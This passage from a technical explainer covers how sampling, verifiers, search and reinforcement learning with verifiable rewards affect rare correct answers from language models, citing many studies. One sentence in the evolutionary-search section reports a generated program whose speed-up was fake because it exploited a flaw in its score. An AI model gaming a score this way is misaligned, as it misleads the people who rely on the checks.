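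This is because easy problems are solved early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.9 and half are like the RARE case, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt at each problem, 94% of the accepted outputs are correct. With unlimited attempts, this falls to 63%. If accepting a correct output gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 4, each acceptance on a RARE problem loses 2.7 on average, so the user does better to give up on those problems.

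### High scores without high quality

With a graded score, best-of-N can return the highest-scoring sample without a fixed acceptance threshold. But that sample may have scored highly either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it.

Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

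Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Quality still rises with N in this model, but more slowly than the score. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much.

Quality falls only if some of the scorer's mistakes are rare and large. Suppose the scorer in the RARE case ranks correct outputs above almost all wrong ones, but gives its highest score to one wrong output in 10,000 samples. Best-of-N then succeeds when the samples include a correct output and none of these overrated ones.

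| N | Correct output returned |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with their 6-billion-parameter verifier. Accuracy on GSM8K improved as they sampled up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and selected outputs with the smaller models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-N followed

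R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data is needed. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score best-of-N reached grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

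Their theory explains why growth is so slow. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over an average response is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p, in this formula only, is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, a larger N can still help. Beyond that point, only more comparisons raise the limit. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

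The measurements fit this pattern well, but for the smallest reward model they fit a simple logarithm almost as well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990). Both studies measure agreement with a larger reward model, so they don't show how people would rate the selected outputs.

### Votes weighted by a reward model

Combining scores with votes reduces the influence of a single overrated sample. Each sample's vote counts in proportion to its score, and the answer with the highest total wins. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu and colleagues proved limits for both plain and weighted voting. With unlimited samples, weighted voting selects the answer with the largest product of its probability and its average score.

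In the RARE case, the main wrong answer is 30 times as likely as the correct one, so the correct answer wins a weighted vote only if its average score is more than 30 times as high. Many reward models cannot give scores that far apart. Weighting helps more on easier questions, and Wu and colleagues consistently got better results from weighted votes than from plain ones.

Cobbe and colleagues instead took a majority vote among only the highest-ranked solutions. Using the top three to five worked best with 100 samples, and using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. This can help a rare correct answer win, because the ranking removes most of the wrong answers before the vote. It also protects against solutions that the verifier overrates, if their answers differ from one another.

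### Narrowing the gap

Combining several imperfect verifiers can help if they make different errors. If 2% of outputs are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, then 27% of the outputs it accepts are correct. If a second verifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 87% of the outputs that both accept are correct. If the second makes exactly the same errors as the first, it adds nothing.

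Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested 33 reward models and language-model judges as verifiers. The accuracy of the answers these verifiers selected differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gave bad verifiers too much influence. Weights learned from fully labelled data did up to 11.2 points better than the simple average, but such data is rarely available.

Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly without labels. It converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least informative verifiers, and infers how accurate the others are from how often they agree. It uses labels for 1% of the data to estimate what share of answers is correct. The calculation assumes that verifiers err independently once the true answer is known, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

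Even so, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% with answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a model without extended reasoning, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model. Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

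#### When a model judges its own answers

Current models still do much better with five attempts than with one. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, the extra attempts add 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026). A user gets these gains only if they can identify a successful attempt.

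Buvanesh and colleagues studied whether more judging would help. They had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, produce 128 candidates for each problem and then judge them. The problems came from the HMMT mathematics competition, a set of 131 programming tasks, and a collection of puzzles.

Take one correct and one wrong candidate, and let m be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. This chance splits into two parts:

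m = m² + m × (1 − m)

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. If m is 0.6, they are 0.36 and 0.24. Averaging scores over repeated judgments removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. The ranking becomes more consistent, so m may rise from 0.6 toward 1, where the variance is zero and the model always prefers the wrong candidate. If m starts at 0.4, averaging is more likely to help.

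In the experiments, variance generally fell as the models did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimated that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the amount of judging grew.

SCORPIO shuffles the candidates into groups of four, has the model score each group together, then repeats this with new groups. Seeing several candidates at once makes it easier to notice where they differ. On the mathematics problems and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the strongest alternative, while on the programming tasks all the methods reached similar accuracy. Averaged over both models and all three sets, the selected answers still scored 14.3 points below pass@128. Groups of eight increased the bias on the programming tasks, so larger groups are not always better.

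### Guiding the generator while it works

All the methods so far choose among finished outputs, so they work only if at least one output is correct. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will produce a fully correct solution about once in ten billion attempts. If an exact checker can judge every step, a program can instead sample 50 candidates for the first step, keep a correct one, and continue from there. This gives it a 95% chance of completing all ten steps with 500 short samples.

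The checker lets the program save each successful step and start the next one from it, without making any step more likely to succeed. Independent sampling needs all ten steps to succeed in the same attempt.

A weaker checker loses much of this benefit because errors accumulate. If it accepts 90% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted steps are correct. A program that keeps one accepted step each time then has a 1.7% chance of getting all ten right. That is far better than the one in ten billion chance without a checker, but still low enough that search programs usually carry several partial solutions forward.

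#### Tree search

Wu and colleagues' REBASE is a search of this kind. After each step, a step-level reward model scores all the partial solutions, and the program divides the next round of samples among them. A partial solution with score R gets a share proportional to exp(R / T), where T sets how strongly the program favours high scores. If T = 0.2 and three partial solutions score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they get 14, 2 and 0 of the next 16 samples.

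The table compares REBASE with independent sampling on MATH500. Both used votes weighted by the reward model to choose the final answer.

| Generator | Independent sampling | REBASE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 samples) | 45.0% (32 samples) |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 samples) | 46.8% (32 samples) |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 samples) | 49.2% (32 samples) |

For the two smaller models, REBASE used less than a sixth of the computation. It helped on harder problems, but independent sampling did about as well on easy ones. Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate method, did worse than independent sampling with the same amount of computation. It estimates a step's value by generating continuations, many of which never become finished answers.

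A model can also guide its own search. Buvanesh and colleagues used SCORPIO to score partial programs and select the final one, and accuracy on the programming tasks was up to 10 points higher than with earlier scoring methods. The same group scoring did not raise the best accuracy on those tasks when the model only chose among finished programs.

#### Evolutionary search

Some problems, such as making code run faster or packing more circles into a square, have no natural sequence of steps, but a program can score a complete attempt. Evolutionary program search keeps a pool of working programs with their scores. In each round, it prompts a model with some of the best programs, asks for improved versions, runs them and adds the good ones to the pool.

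This changes the prompt and therefore the generator's distribution. A program that is very unlikely as a first answer may be fairly likely as a small revision of a program already in the prompt. Suppose the best solution needs 20 separate improvements, each with a 1% chance per attempt. The chance of making all 20 in one attempt is 10⁻⁴⁰, but finding them one at a time takes about 2,000 attempts. The score has to rise with each improvement, because a test that only checks whether the final goal has been reached gives every partial solution the same score.

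When no program can score an attempt, a model can judge it instead. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly combines small groups of its own solutions into new ones. *V1* added comparisons between pairs of solutions to choose which ones to build on, and this reduced the number of rounds needed on AIME 2025. Progress was slower when each solution was scored separately than when no verifier was used. Buvanesh and colleagues found that a larger pool of solutions could make plain aggregation less accurate. Selecting solutions with SCORPIO reversed the decline and improved results on programming tasks by 11 points.

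Evolutionary search also builds on any program that exploits a flaw in its score. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, one program's speed-up was fake. A search that measured only speed would have ranked that program above the reference solution and started the next round from it.

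## What reinforcement learning does to rare correct outputs

Choosing among samples doesn't change the generator, so a user who wants another rare correct output has to search again. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker's results to change the generator. In the RARE case, successful training would turn an answer that comes up twice in 100 attempts into the usual answer. But a model learns only from the attempts it makes during training, and on some problems none of them is correct.

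### How training rewards a correct attempt

Most of the studies below use the GRPO algorithm. For each training problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, usually 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
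4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

With one correct attempt in eight, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If seven of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only 0.38. A rare success therefore strongly affects training, provided the model produces it.

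If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a group of attempts a zero-advantage group. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | One group of 8 | One group of 32 | 20 groups of 8 |
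|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 (RARE) | 15% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 15% |

The last column is for a training run that visits each problem 20 times, assuming p stays constant. In practice, p changes even when every attempt at a problem fails, because each weight update affects all problems.

Training also widens the gap between common and uncommon correct outputs. If one correct solution has a probability of 0.10 and another 0.01, the model samples the common one ten times as often, so training rewards it ten times as often.

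### Trained models fall behind when attempts are plentiful

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR enables models to solve problems they could not solve before. They compared each model's pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one that reads images. They used the same prompt and a sampling temperature of 0.6 for both versions of each model.

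The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. The success rates on individual problems explain the change. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva problems with a success rate near 1 and fewer with a low one, but also more that it never solved.

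Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that were already in its distribution, without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the original model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the original model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the original model did so on five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six. This shows that the original models could reach some rare answers through valid reasoning. However, the AIME sample is very small, and the trained model stayed ahead on AIME when Wen and colleagues counted only answers with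 valid reasoning.

A further argument uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for text the model predicts well. For two AIME problems, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 16 of its own answers and 16 from its trained version. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the original model's answers. This is weak evidence that the original model would produce them, because it covers only two problems and because one very unlikely token barely changes the perplexity of a long answer. In a 1,000-token answer, replacing a token of probability 1 with one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity by only 0.7% but makes the answer 1,000 times less likely.

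Changes to the reinforcement learning setup made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and on test problems similar to the training set, the trained models' pass@1 was always more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Increasing the group size to 32 attempts improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's did not close the gap either. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

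Many of the answers that RLVR brings forward were not rare before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Four or five attempts would have been enough for a typical problem, so greedy decoding made the original model look much weaker than it was.

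Some reports of a crossing are based on very little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

### How rare answers disappear

Ideal training would not lose any correct answers. The formula for preference training also applies here, with a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier self, the success rate becomes

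p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is higher than p for any p between 0 and 1. If e^(1/β) is 100, p rises from 0.02 to 0.67, or from 0.001 to 0.09. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) therefore attributes the losses at large k, which it calls pass@k inversion, to training on small groups of samples.

Zhou's account centres on boundary problems, which the original model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This puts p between about 0.002 and 0.1, a range that includes the RARE case. At p = 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so the problem usually has no direct influence on the update. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's outputs less varied overall, so the correct answer can become too unlikely to sample before training has rewarded it often enough.

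A simplified model shows why the pass@k curves cross. Zhou assumes that after training, the language model always answers correctly on problems where p is at least some threshold, and always wrongly on the others. Pass@k then rises by (1 − p)ᵏ on a problem above the threshold and falls by 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ on one below it. With a threshold of 0.1, pass@k on a problem with p = 0.3 rises by 70 points at k = 1 but by almost nothing at k = 100, where the original model was already nearly certain to succeed. On the RARE problem, pass@k falls by only 2 points at k = 1 but by 87 at k = 100.

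Zhou tested the account by training Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou reports a 39-point fall in pass@256 on boundary problems, but the size of that fall is doubtful because Zhou counts 654 lost problems among the boundary ones and only 201 among all problems.

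The proposed remedy gives better evidence. Before training on a problem, the program draws eight attempts from the original model. If none is correct, it ignores the reward for that problem and penalises the model for drifting from its original distribution. With this method, pass@1 reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, and both were higher than with ordinary GRPO in all three runs. In single runs, leaving those problems out gave 26.7% and 70.5%, and stopping GRPO early gave 25.0% and 70.2%. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from training for too long. All these results come from one model on mathematics problems.

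Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, put more weight on the length of training. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256 and it narrows the output distribution.

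In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes. Between the 5th and 20th passes, the model's average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the average share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A group of failures has zero advantage if the training rule subtracts the group's average, but a rule that skips this step can give every failure a negative reward. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. In the RARE case, suppose this halves the main wrong answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.30 and all other outputs gain in proportion.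 The success rate then rises from 0.02 to 0.035, although the model has never sampled a correct answer.

During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that a fall in average pass@256 does not prove that the model has gained nothing. The arithmetic is right, but chance also moves problems in both directions. If a model has a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, without any training.

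### Harder problems, longer runs and help from a teacher

If the original model can solve nearly all of a benchmark's problems with enough attempts, there is little room for new successes. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore collected problems that open models failed to solve. They started with 53,682 school-level competition problems, removed those with ambiguous answers or answers that a checker might misread, and kept only those whose answers a stronger model, o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, could reproduce. They gave each of 21 open models 1,024 attempts at every remaining problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and on 41, all eleven starting models did.

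Each trained model is tested on the problems that its own starting model failed. The table shows how many of these it solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Method | Failed by the starting model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Longer RLVR | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | RLVR | 99 | 21 (21%) |
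| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

With longer training, the model solved two more problems. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its higher sampling temperature and efforts to keep its outputs varied helped it explore. Distillation solved far more problems, but the researchers caution that the models and training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

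Not all the successes in this table are evidence of new ability. A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.0005 per attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. A set of problems chosen because a model failed them will therefore include some where it was merely unlucky, and the starting model would solve a few of those in 1,024 new attempts. Luck could explain part of a gain of six or nine problems out of 115, but it is a less convincing explanation for 21 out of 99, and much less for 77 out of 116.

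Larger models may gain more at the start of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The study describes this as an expansion of what the model can solve, followed by sharpening. Some of the early rise might come from simpler changes, such as putting the answer where the checker looks for it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, formatting accounted for most of the effect of short training. Another 2,000 steps of training after scores had apparently levelled off raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training can improve more than the format.

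#### A curriculum with worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to give training something to reward on problems the model cannot yet solve. Each round of their curriculum has three stages:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how hard the problem is for that model.
2. A stronger model writes worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on them directly.
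3. GRPO continues on a mixture that includes hard problems but enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than at the start. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

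The curriculum's gains do not show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the worked solutions add reasoning from another model. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 10% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts in this study, but Fu and colleagues, who call the same model DeepSeek-8B, measured 76.9% with a single attempt. The outputs may have hit a length limit or failed a strict checker. If so, part of the improvement could come from finishing answers properly.

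### Agents that search for information

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports that a trained agent pulls ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grows, the opposite of a crossing. The agent is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one tool, which searches ten paragraphs of text. Some questions require two independent searches. For others, called bridge questions, the agent needs the result of one search to write the next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent first has to find out who the director is.

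The researchers trained the agent with GRPO on 200 questions of these two types. They then gave the original and trained agents 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions per type, with up to five rounds of searching. As a control, they added 100 mathematics problems without the tool, a task the training had not covered.

| | Original solved | Trained solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
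| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained agent scored 33.5% with one attempt, compared with 36.3% for the original, but overtook it at around four attempts. According to the study, training taught the agent to solve questions that it previously could not solve in any number of attempts.

The counts are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect and each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, five or more gains out of six would occur 11% of the time. In the mathematics row, three problems were gained and three were lost without any relevant training. If two agents each have a 1% chance of solving a question on any attempt, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them solves it in 64 attempts, so a dozen such questions would produce about six changes by chance.

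The case is stronger when both search tasks are combined, with ten gains and two losses, a result that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers also trained a copy of the agent to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine bridge questions that this copy missed, while the copy solved only one that the reinforcement-learning agent missed. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The study supports the claim that reinforcement learning preserves coverage better than imitation on this task, but is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. It also covers only one small model and one tool.

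The researchers conclude that training shifted probability towards search strategies that the original agent already used and that more often led to a correct answer. Training did not make the agent search in more rounds, since the original and trained agents both stopped improving after two. The original agent produced an average of 40 different sequences of searches per bridge question, the trained agent 46 and the imitating agent 15.

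### Rewarding a group for a single success

If ordinary training sacrifices coverage, one remedy is to train for pass@k directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, shows what this changes. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a score fastest. For one problem, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives

gradient of pass@k = k × (1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p

For each problem, training for pass@10 has the same gradient direction as ordinary training, but the weight on the problem changes. The weight is 8.3 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, 0.02 for one it solves half the time, and almost zero for one it solves 90% of the time. Training for pass@10 therefore concentrates on hard problems, and even those the model solves half the time contribute little.

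A larger weight cannot help if the model never samples a correct answer. At p = 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only failures, and these groups give a zero signal whatever the weight. Yu therefore recommends pass@k for diagnosing how well a model explores, but not as a training objective.

Training for pass@k can still help with rare correct answers that the model does sample. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) calculates an attempt's advantage by comparing sets of k attempts that include it with sets that do not. Suppose k = 4 and only one of eight attempts is correct. Every set that includes it succeeds and every set without it fails, so its advantage is 1. If four attempts are correct, 34 of the 35 sets that leave out a given correct attempt still succeed, so its advantage is only 1/35. If five are correct, every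 set of four succeeds, so the advantage is zero and the problem does not contribute to the training update.

Their method also reduces random variation in the gradient. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it improved pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama 3.2 3B compared with an earlier pass@k method. It also did better than GRPO. Yu's objection therefore applies to problems where successes are too rare to sample, but the method can still preserve coverage on other problems.

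Training to raise pass@k can lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with an easy problem, which the model solves with probability 0.86, and a hard one, which it solves with probability 0.10. The model represents the two problems almost identically, but they need different answers, so a change that helps one harms the other. Training for pass@10 weights the hard problem about 19 million times as heavily as the easy one, so a training step raises pass@10 and lowers pass@1.

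Suppose training lowers the easy problem's success rate to 0.70 and raises the hard problem's to 0.15. Average pass@1 falls from 48% to 42.5%, while average pass@10 rises from 83% to 90%. This change would help a user who has a reliable checker and ten attempts, but hurt one who takes the first answer.

### Replacing a few tokens

Comparing pass@k curves shows what a trained model can solve but not which of its choices account for its difference from the original model. Zhang and colleagues, whose test of power sampling on AIME found no clear gain, also combined the original and trained models within a single answer. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

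At every step, the original and trained models both compute probabilities for the next token. If they agree on the most probable token, the program samples from the original model. Otherwise, it takes the trained model's most probable token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the resulting answers recovered 90.5% of its gain in pass@1 (95% interval 77% to 109%).

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
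|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Original, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, original's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Token replacement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

All the answers with replaced tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the original model to start with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so the original model must have had some ability that its usual openings did not bring out. The 35% figure is uncertain because the improvement was 3.2 points and the original model's score varied by about two points between runs. Forcing it to start with "Alright, I" instead reduced the improvement to 1.6 points.

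The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Most changed ordinary wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that forced this word into the original model's answers made them worse. Forcing it at section headings that followed a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on making a suitable choice at a particular point, which a fixed rule cannot do.

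Replacing a small share of tokens can change an answer considerably, because the model continues from each replacement. Answers with 4% of their tokens replaced averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the original model and 6,504 for the trained one. The 4% figure therefore does not mean that training changed only 4% of the reasoning.

#### Higher accuracy without the loss of coverage

With 256 attempts, the original and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. Token replacement solved 67.5%, which was 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the original (−0.3 to 10.7). The second interval includes zero, so the lead over the original could be chance. The order was the same for a model with 8 billion parameters, with 72.5% for token replacement, 68.3% for the original and 66.8% for the trained model.

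Zhang and colleagues tested whether switching between the two models from one answer to the next would work as well as token replacement. They generated 92% of answers with the trained model and the rest with the original, which gave the same pass@1. However, this mixture solved only 61.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, fewer than token replacement did.

The result suggests that two effects of training, better choices and narrower outputs, can be separated. Over 16 attempts, the original model began its answers in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in 3.2, while token replacement gave 9.7. Token replacement has to run both models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts do not use equal amounts of computation.

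Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning that the original model could not produce. The combined system differs from either model alone, and no finite number of attempts can show everything a model can produce.

### Telling redistribution from new ability

A language model gives every text some probability, so showing that the original model gives a correct solution some probability doesn't settle the debate. Redistribution in the strict sense could raise a success rate from one in ten million to nearly 1, which would be a new ability for anyone who can make only 1,000 attempts. A more useful measure is how many attempts the original model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. On the 29 GSM8K problems, the original model needed only a few.

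Reinforcement learning could also produce new abilities by making familiar steps more likely. In the earlier ten-step example, the model gets each step right 10% of the time, so it completes the full solution once in ten billion attempts. Training on this problem alone would almost never produce a correct solution to reward. But training on easier problems that need only one or two of the steps might raise the success rate of each step to 90%, and the model would then complete the full solution about 35% of the time.

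The evidence so far suggests that RLVR on small open models mainly shifts probability among answers the original models could already produce. The original models usually catch up within a few hundred attempts, and they often reach their rare correct answers through valid reasoning. The MATH-Beyond results are consistent with some new ability, most clearly for Skywork-OR1. None of these studies shows the effect of the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

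A decisive experiment would begin with problems that the original model fails in 10,000 attempts, which puts p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence for a problem chosen in advance. Researchers would then sample the same model another 10,000 times per problem to see how many it solves without training. They would also try better prompts, since an opening word alone can recover part of the gain. They would train the model only on easier problems, without solutions from a stronger model, and repeat the training several times. The test problems would need answers that are hard to guess, or the researchers would need to check the reasoning.

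If the trained models then solved many more test problems in every run than the original model did in its second 10,000 attempts, the original model's occasional successes could not explain the gain. If the original model could solve the same problems with better prompts or the extra attempts, redistribution would be enough to explain the gain.

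## Facts a model can recognise but rarely states

When a model fails a mathematics problem 10,000 times, it is hard to tell what it lacks. Short factual questions are simpler because the model doesn't have to work out the answer. A model that never names a book's author in 1,000 attempts may not have learned the name, or may have learned it but almost never produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models have learned but do not state.

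### Knowledge as a ranking

They define knowledge as the ability to score correct answers above wrong ones. For one question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

If K is 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, which counts as perfect knowledge in the paper. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question.

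K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The study tried three: the likelihood of the answer, the same likelihood normalised for length, and the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple linear classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

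In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also named B58.

| Answer | Likelihood | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
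| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, so K can be perfect even when the probe isn't confident in the right answers.

### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and a larger model marked them. If the source database's answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

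The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 50% for Mistral.

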